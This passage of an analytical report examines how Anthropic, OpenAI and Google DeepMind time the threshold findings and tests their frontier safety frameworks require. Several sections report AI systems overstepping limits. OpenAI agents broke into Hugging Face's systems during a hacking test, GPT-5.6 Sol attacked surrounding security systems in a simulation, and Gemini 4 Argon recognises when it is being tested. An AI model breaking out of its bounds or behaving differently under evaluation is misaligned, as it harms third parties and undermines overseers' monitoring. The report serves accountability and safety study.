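These judgements are compatible. METR treats the automated-research threshold as an early warning because a doubling, though not dangerous in itself, could start a feedback loop. Faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research again, until capabilities grew faster than anyone could test or protect the models. A company could be at the start of that process with models that couldn't yet cause a catastrophe, so low current risk is a poor reason not to declare an early warning.

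METR's evidence for its view is mainly in the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

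METR judged overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, Rodriguez says, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

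Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and METR found them hard to interpret. If they were even roughly right, a twelvefold gain in productivity was producing only a twofold gain in progress, so Anthropic had good reason to distinguish between productivity and progress in its policy.

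METR also found no serious bottleneck that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its general conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its findings did depend on material that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

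That reason is credible, because details of how a leading company makes its training more efficient would help its rivals, and faster rivals could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also covered the evidence needed to decide whether Anthropic had met its threshold, so outsiders have to trust either METR's judgement or the company's.

The terms were still better than those of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers had access only to the internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

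Because Anthropic hadn't found that any model had crossed the threshold, its policy didn't oblige it to commission either review. A compulsory review would have required Anthropic to show the reviewers everything in its Risk Report that it could legally share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice of reviewer. Even then, the reviewers couldn't have published proprietary details, so the public might have seen little more.

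METR's independence has limits too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules, and a researcher who receives an offer must now step aside. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, but it acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at those companies. It also depends on the companies' cooperation for access. These pressures would mostly push METR towards agreeing with Anthropic, which makes its disagreement about the threshold more persuasive. METR could still have erred in the other direction, because many people in its field already feared runaway acceleration.

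### How firm is the doubling?

METR's figure of 1.9 describes the whole period from October 2025 to October 2026, whereas Anthropic's August claim concerned the models of 15 July. By the time METR published, Anthropic had finished training two more models, Models 3 and 4, which raised the estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, in one of Anthropic's system cards, was about 1.7. In late September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The case for a crossing was therefore stronger in October than in July.

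The estimate also depends on how one draws the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart under other assumptions. If the first Mythos model was a one-off jump, the trend after it is about 1.63 times as steep as before. If Anthropic's researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from that model, the figure is 1.69. dprkay guessed that the pace had recently reached about double but had been nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, Anthropic was right in August, and its threshold was crossed in the autumn, if at all. These are one person's quick fits to a handful of points, and METR had data that dprkay lacked, but they show that careful readers of the same chart can reach figures above or below two.

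Anthropic's baseline is easier to dispute. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's assessment, includes METR's own reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a later doubling less impressive. The benchmark index also focuses on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But METR also noted signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

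The policy's wording can change the answer even if everyone accepts METR's numbers. Call the old rate 1 and the new rate 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors account for the remaining 0.2, and Anthropic would have progressed at a rate of 1.2 without AI's help. On a strict reading, the company must double the rate it would expect without that help, and

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67

falls short. On a looser reading, the policy requires only that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling, and 80% is plenty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't giving its official view, read the assessment alongside the policy and thought the company had already crossed the line.

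Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own research in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar metric, although in many cases its researchers valued the help enough to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, where tasks are messier. He relies mostly on data from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic has released less. His objection is a good reason to doubt forecasts of runaway progress, but less clearly a reason to think that Anthropic is below its threshold, which refers to aggregate AI capabilities and doesn't explicitly require them to be useful outside the tests.

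### Anthropic's reply and its share offering

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," he wrote. He defended the redactions by saying that the missing evidence was proprietary and could help competitors accelerate their own research. His reply is consistent with Anthropic being near the threshold and unsure whether it had crossed it, but it doesn't explain why the company should resolve that doubt by concluding that it had not.

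Anthropic will soon have to answer to investors as well. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed an S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public, with the American securities regulator. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so Anthropic has a new reason to be accurate about how fast its research is moving and what its safety policy might require. The effect on the timing of a finding is harder to predict. Investors might welcome the news that a company has doubled its rate of progress, which would reward an early announcement, but they might also worry about the delays and regulation that could follow.

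### Late recognition, disputed criteria or delay

Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic postponed a test. It published its Risk Report within the permitted time and was estimating throughout how much AI was accelerating its research. The open question is about its determination of whether the threshold had been met.

Late recognition explains part of it, because a doubling that began in early 2026 would have been hard to confirm by July. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic had recognised by August that it might have exceeded a factor of two and had said so in the private version.

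The disputed criteria explain more of the result. The estimate was 1.97, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and there were two defensible readings of the baseline, so honest people could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. Because the policy required a positive determination that it had, this uncertainty worked in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic wrote that rule, so it bears some responsibility for the result even if every analyst judged the evidence fairly.

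The case for strategic delay rests on the incentive and on the difference between the two versions of the report. A positive finding could have required Anthropic to undergo an outside review and, if it had a clear lead, to slow down. OpenAI's modest results later made the question of a lead more awkward, though one rival's figures were hardly clear evidence about all of them. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure on determinations under the old policy.

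However, Anthropic gave METR far more access than its policy required and let it publish a conclusion that contradicted the company's own. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and admitted that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had revealed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Inviting METR in two days before publishing its denial would have been unwise if Anthropic had been trying to hide that it had crossed the threshold.

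Internal records could narrow this down by showing when an estimate first came close to two, whether anyone proposed declaring the threshold met, and who chose the wording of the public version. Without them, the most defensible reading is that Anthropic resolved a real doubt in the way that burdened it least, which doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith.

METR's conclusion doesn't start the 30-day clock, and Models 3 and 4 were already beyond the period that the August report covered.

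## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Like Anthropic, OpenAI sets itself no deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A finding at its highest level could hurt the company badly, because it promised to stop developing such a model until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that level. It made the formal finding 25 days later and began releasing Astra two days after that. In February, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard that a lower level called for. OpenAI replied that the duty applied only to models with a further ability, which it had no reliable way to measure.

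### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

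In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI must secure a High model against theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model needs further safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote these rules in April 2025, it hadn't decided what the safeguards for Critical models should be, so it committed to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

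Delaying an evaluation is most tempting at the Critical level. A High finding mainly affects a launch, and OpenAI has to test a major model before launching it anyway. A Critical finding can stop research months before there is a product to sell, when few people outside the company know how the model performs.

When it announced the 2025 framework, OpenAI said that a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decisions. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. After reading the test results, the group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI set no time limit on that research, but it promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed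 likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the group's finding.

### From compute steps to deployments

OpenAI originally planned to test much more often. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic estimated for leading models, that would mean a test about every ten weeks. A dedicated Preparedness team would also report monthly to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, who could change the frequency.

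| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Throughout training, including at each doubling of effective compute | Before deploying a covered model; during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Regular reports | Monthly, unless the recipients change this | One for each covered model |
| Condition for release | Safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
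| Model forecast to become Critical | No further work on capabilities without sufficient safeguards | Additional safeguards during development |
| Critical cyber ability | Exploits flaws in all software projects | Exploits flaws in many well-protected critical systems |

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, including agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. But it would allow a model's effective compute to grow eightfold during training without a required test, unless OpenAI's own forecasts indicated severe risk. The 2023 version would have called for three tests during that growth.

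Other changes made the rules stricter or at least more realistic. Taken literally, the old wording required a model to exploit flaws in *all* software projects, which no model was likely to do, so the new wording made a Critical finding possible much sooner. OpenAI also began to describe in detail the safeguards that a High model needed.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies. It has since included harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, in the risk tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

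### Short tests and late tests

OpenAI released the 2025 framework shortly after press reports that it had cut its safety reviews from months to days since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

In the framework, OpenAI argued that it needed faster, automated tests because it could now improve and release models more often, as better reasoning unlocked new abilities without as much training. It also called for occasional deeper studies to check that the automated tests still worked. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but only for abilities that developers already know how to measure. The deeper studies are the easiest part for a company in a hurry to skip, because the advisory group decides whether to request one.

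A test that is too short can miss a dangerous ability, and a test that starts too late can find it only after launch. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 June and launches it on 1 July, and that testers need six weeks to find a dangerous ability. If they get five days in late June, they finish before launch but find nothing, so the company may never add the safeguards. If they start a full test on launch day, they find the ability in mid-August, after customers have used the model without the safeguards for six weeks.

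A deadline would prevent the late test but could encourage more short ones, while a minimum testing period might prevent short tests but encourage late ones. Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2024, when it doubled the interval between tests to give staff more time for each.

The motives can differ too. A company that shortens its tests gets its product to market sooner, which it would want even if a bad result carried no obligations. The 2025 reports are therefore evidence that OpenAI felt commercial pressure, but they reveal little about whether it timed its tests to avoid a finding.

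### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing test

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which use professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. Every earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three and completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

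The evidence was still mixed. OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because it wasn't consistent enough, yet the two models scored 87% and 90% on the consistency test. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts.

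OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out High capability and applied its safeguards against misuse, as it had done in biology for ChatGPT agent. Outside testers had found six jailbreaks that got every sample request they tried past one layer of these safeguards. OpenAI decided it didn't need to delay the launch, because other layers remained and it could fix the gaps.

But when OpenAI uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report for internal use.

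Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and violations could cost millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

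OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. It admitted that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading, because it describes the danger of a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

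Critics point out that the list of required safeguards beside that explanation contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, long before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

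The critics' reading fits the wording of the duty better, while OpenAI's fits its stated purpose. However, the framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in *any* category. Without an autonomy condition, this would also apply to any model that is High in biology, so OpenAI may well have had the condition in mind throughout.

In practice, both readings depend on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI's framework allows it to meet the standard for misalignment safeguards by showing that a model can't act autonomously. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI therefore had to show that the model lacked autonomy or add other safeguards, whereas OpenAI's own reading imposed a duty only if the model was autonomous. The critics' reading puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which had no robust test that could have met it.

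To assess whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the advisory group. The Midas Project objected that the company's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. US government testers also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to confidently deny that the model had long-range autonomy, but doesn't prove that it did, because the framework's definition requires a model to carry out an entire severe attack, including deceiving people where necessary.

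OpenAI resolved two similar doubts about the same model in opposite ways. It assumed that the model might have High cyber ability because it couldn't rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although it had no definitive test for it. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse ready, but not adequate protections for internal use, and those protections could have restricted its own use of its best coding model. This gave the company a reason to prefer its interpretation, though it may also have sincerely believed it.

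The problem in this case was that the duty had no clear starting point until someone could measure autonomy. OpenAI had named long-range autonomy as a research subject in April 2025 and still lacked a robust test nearly ten months later. Such a test is hard to build, and OpenAI had begun monitoring internal models in the meantime. Clarifying the wording of the duty would have been much easier, and the company had been planning for a High model since at least December 2025. Nothing in this case suggests that OpenAI tested the model's cyber abilities late.

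### After the Hugging Face break-in

Internal use became a more urgent concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI attributed the attack to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

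Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were asking whether OpenAI had crossed its red lines, and linked the incident to the February dispute. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that OpenAI and its competitors consistently set aside safety commitments that conflicted with shipping a model. Astra later became the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the unreleased model had not received that designation. A single break-in doesn't meet the Critical definition, which requires a model to defeat many well-protected systems or devise new kinds of attack, but it was a good reason to test promptly whether the model could do more.

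OpenAI had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, and hadn't monitored every run in which models could use tools. Even under the critics' reading, the framework might not have closed this gap, because a test isn't clearly a "large-scale internal deployment".

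OpenAI announced in the same post that it would revise the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. OpenAI had already changed some rules, and now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training.

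The monitoring rule applies to any model as capable as one OpenAI already has, so the duty doesn't depend on the company finding a new threat. This leaves less room for delay than the Critical threshold does. The rule also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI may have weakened its testing organisation at the same time. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its work to other groups. The effect would depend on whether those groups had the same staff, time and access to senior executives.

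### Astra from doubt to release

After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Can't rule out Critical | Pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls; monitors all agentic use |
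| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Many Astra tasks remain on pause; its largest planned reinforcement learning run is on hold |
| 28 August | No formal finding yet | Restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Continues to hold back some smaller experimental runs; plans limited access to advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Begins release with those limits in place |

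OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what OpenAI learned between 7 August and 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In other expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

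This evidence is far better than a few days of preliminary tests could provide, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to wait before making a determination. The company also announced its doubt within a day and restricted its own research before the evidence was complete, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hide the result.

The wait doesn't seem to have delayed safeguards during development. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to add these safeguards even if it only forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI introduced new controls on 7 August. By 18 August, it required the strictest security for all work on Astra and had paused any that didn't yet comply.

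The duty to halt development is less clear. OpenAI continued to train and test Astra wherever it could meet the new controls, and it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before the formal finding. If it had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, it would have had to halt all development or show that it had already specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. By 1 September it could announce both the finding and the safeguards. On a strict reading, the 25 days between those dates let OpenAI avoid a complete halt.

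OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced on 7 August were the safeguards the framework required it to specify, so the duty to halt never applied. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the 2025 framework has a long appendix on safeguards for High models but none for Critical models, and OpenAI described the new controls only in general terms. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra.

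The 2023 framework would probably have led to a tougher response. In one of its examples, OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months and stops training it until safeguards are in place. Under that framework, the doubt of 7 August might have been enough to stop all work on Astra's capabilities. The 2025 changes gave OpenAI more room to continue while it investigated.

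The finding didn't delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards already sufficient but wouldn't give a release date. OpenAI announced the launch two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new protections. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks. Trusted users would get more access later.

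OpenAI's own figures suggest that these safeguards were an improvement. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But 8.5% of the forbidden requests got past Astra's training, so OpenAI also depended on its filters and monitoring. It warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which is a continuing drawback of the finding.

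A longer delay could have occurred before August. OpenAI was already training Astra in July, when it paused some of that work after the Hugging Face incident. The 2023 framework would have called for a test at each doubling of effective compute, which would have helped to date any crossing of the threshold. Under the 2025 rules, the timing of tests during training depended on OpenAI's own forecasts. The company has disclosed when it began to doubt that Astra was below the threshold, but not how long the model might already have been above it.

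## Google DeepMind's early-warning tests and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous-capability threshold as an early warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company is obliged to prepare. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google disclosed this about a month after it made the model available to the public in what it called an "experimental" release. The dispute was over which event counted as the release, and nothing suggests that Google tested the model late.

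### Alerts and response plans

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets them by working out how a model could contribute to severe harm and then identifying the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A model would reach one of the cybersecurity levels, for example, if it let an amateur carry out attacks severe enough to disrupt critical national infrastructure.

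An alert means that a model might reach the critical level before Google tests again, not that it already has. Google then draws up a response plan. Under version 1.0, if the right safeguards weren't ready, Google would pause further deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Closer testing is a sensible response to an early warning, but this wording also let the company respond to an unwelcome result by running more tests instead of pausing.

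Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current listed version, 3.1, took effect in April 2026, says that the company responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. It sets no deadline for this assessment. Most response plans centre on safeguards, but if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first alert came too early, but it also means that the only result of an alert can be that the next one comes later.

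Because each round of tests is costly, Google relies on the safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the assumption behind this, which is that general abilities will improve without large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They don't assume that progress will be slow. If AI systems speed up research, a model could cross a buffer meant to last several months in only weeks.

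### From a compute interval to a release

Version 1.0 suited that assumption because it spaced tests partly by compute. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set each alert to trigger before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the critical level.

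The buffer was therefore roughly as wide as the interval. If a model passed the alert threshold just after one test, it could have used up the whole sixfold margin by the next, leaving

6 ÷ 6 = 1

and so no room for closer testing or new safeguards. Anthropic's first policy left a factor of 1.5 in the same situation. Like Anthropic, Google would have had to be willing to stop work.

Google may never have applied these numbers to a real model. It planned to have version 1.0 in operation by early 2025, but on 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0, which replaced the numbers with a general intention to test its most powerful models regularly.

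Under version 3.1, Google must carry out its main assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it to anyone outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Google usually checks for such changes after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. It may also test more often if progress is outpacing the safety buffer.

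This rule can produce more tests than the old one. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, widely available. At that pace, testing before each release would mean testing far more often than every three months. But Google treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so it may not run a new assessment for every newly named version.

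The larger weakness is the lack of a fixed interval between a test and the next release. Nobody can say how wide the buffer needs to be without knowing when the next assessment will be. A company might also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Google says it manages risk throughout development, but the only full assessment with a firm deadline is the one before external deployment.

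### Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro seven weeks after it published version 2.0.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model, and within days opens it to free users |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, with few safety details |
| 28 April | A fuller model card discloses the cyber alert |
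| 17 June | Google makes the model generally available |
| 29 August | TIME reports a complaint by 60 UK parliamentarians |

The alert concerned "Cyber uplift level 1". Under version 2.0, a model reached that level if its help could cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached it but that a revised model might within the next few months. It said it was putting a response plan in place and had sped up its work on safeguards.

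Google had already explained why it launched the model without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental. She said the purpose of such a release was to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the production launch. She also said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

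There is a reasonable case for waiting, since an experimental model may change within weeks and a detailed report on a version about to be replaced could mislead readers. Google also published both cards well before general availability, earlier than Doshi's explanation required. But anyone could use the experimental version for free, so its release wasn't limited in the usual sense. Someone planning a cyberattack could use it just as easily as the final version.

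In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, the parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They argued that calling the model "experimental" didn't release Google from its obligations once the public could use it. They wanted Google to adopt a common-sense definition of deployment and a fixed timetable for its safety reports.

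Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute. This addressed whether anyone had tested the model, but the letter was largely about when outsiders could read the results.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they carried the commitments out, but they didn't promise to publish a report by a particular day. The critics had a better argument under a 2023 pledge, in which Google and other companies told the White House they would publish reports on all new significant public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. Most people would take that to include a leading model that was available to everyone.

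### What counts as a release

The card of 28 April was 34 days late if the duty to publish began with the experimental release, but 50 days early if it began with general availability. Google could gain the twelve weeks between the two launches by choosing which one triggered the duty, without postponing a test or disputing a score.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025), which covers a related model, refers readers to a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models "that are generally available". Google was therefore still tying its fullest documentation to general availability, the last stage of a launch.

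An experimental release weakens the commercial pressure that normally makes release a fairly robust trigger for obligations. Google could offer Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers, learn from how they used it and advertise its benchmark scores while the formal launch was still months away. A company that can do this loses less by leaving the final paperwork until later.

The delay in this case affected public disclosure more than safeguards. An alert required Google only to prepare, so an earlier model card wouldn't have triggered any new restriction on the model. If the model had reached the critical level and Google had not counted the experimental stage as "deployment", the same ambiguity could have put a dangerous model into public use without the required safeguards. Nobody has shown that Google read its framework that way.

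Version 3.1 largely closes this gap for testing. It defines external deployment as any release to people outside Google, whatever the company calls it. It makes an exception for low-risk deployments, but these must be small, private and restricted to particular groups or organisations, so a release to every free user wouldn't qualify. Google must still judge the risk of these deployments acceptable on the assumption that the model may already have reached a critical level.

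The framework still sets no deadline for publishing test results, and it doesn't require Google to announce an alert. It says that Google *aims* to tell governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google nevertheless continued to report cyber alerts. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models reached the alert threshold, but Google judged that the help they gave attackers fell short of the critical level.

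Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon was much longer and less reassuring. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and described it as "rolling out soon". According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme and took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model became available worldwide after about two weeks. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's safety measures in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October.

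Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also dated October, so some outsiders had the model before the report appeared. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the report was late depends on what counts as a "release". But this time Google did restrict access in the first stage, and the public did not have the model for a month before learning about its dangerous abilities.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google wrote it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google said the same of a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around human oversight. It added safeguards in response.

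Anthropic and OpenAI had said they couldn't rule out that some models had *crossed* a threshold. Google's statement is weaker, because any model that sets off an alert is by definition approaching a critical level. It is also harder to interpret than the older statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't reached the level. Mowshowitz took Google's statement about Argon to mean that the model might have crossed key thresholds. He welcomed the report's length but often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noted that Argon was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested.

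### The incentive at the next threshold

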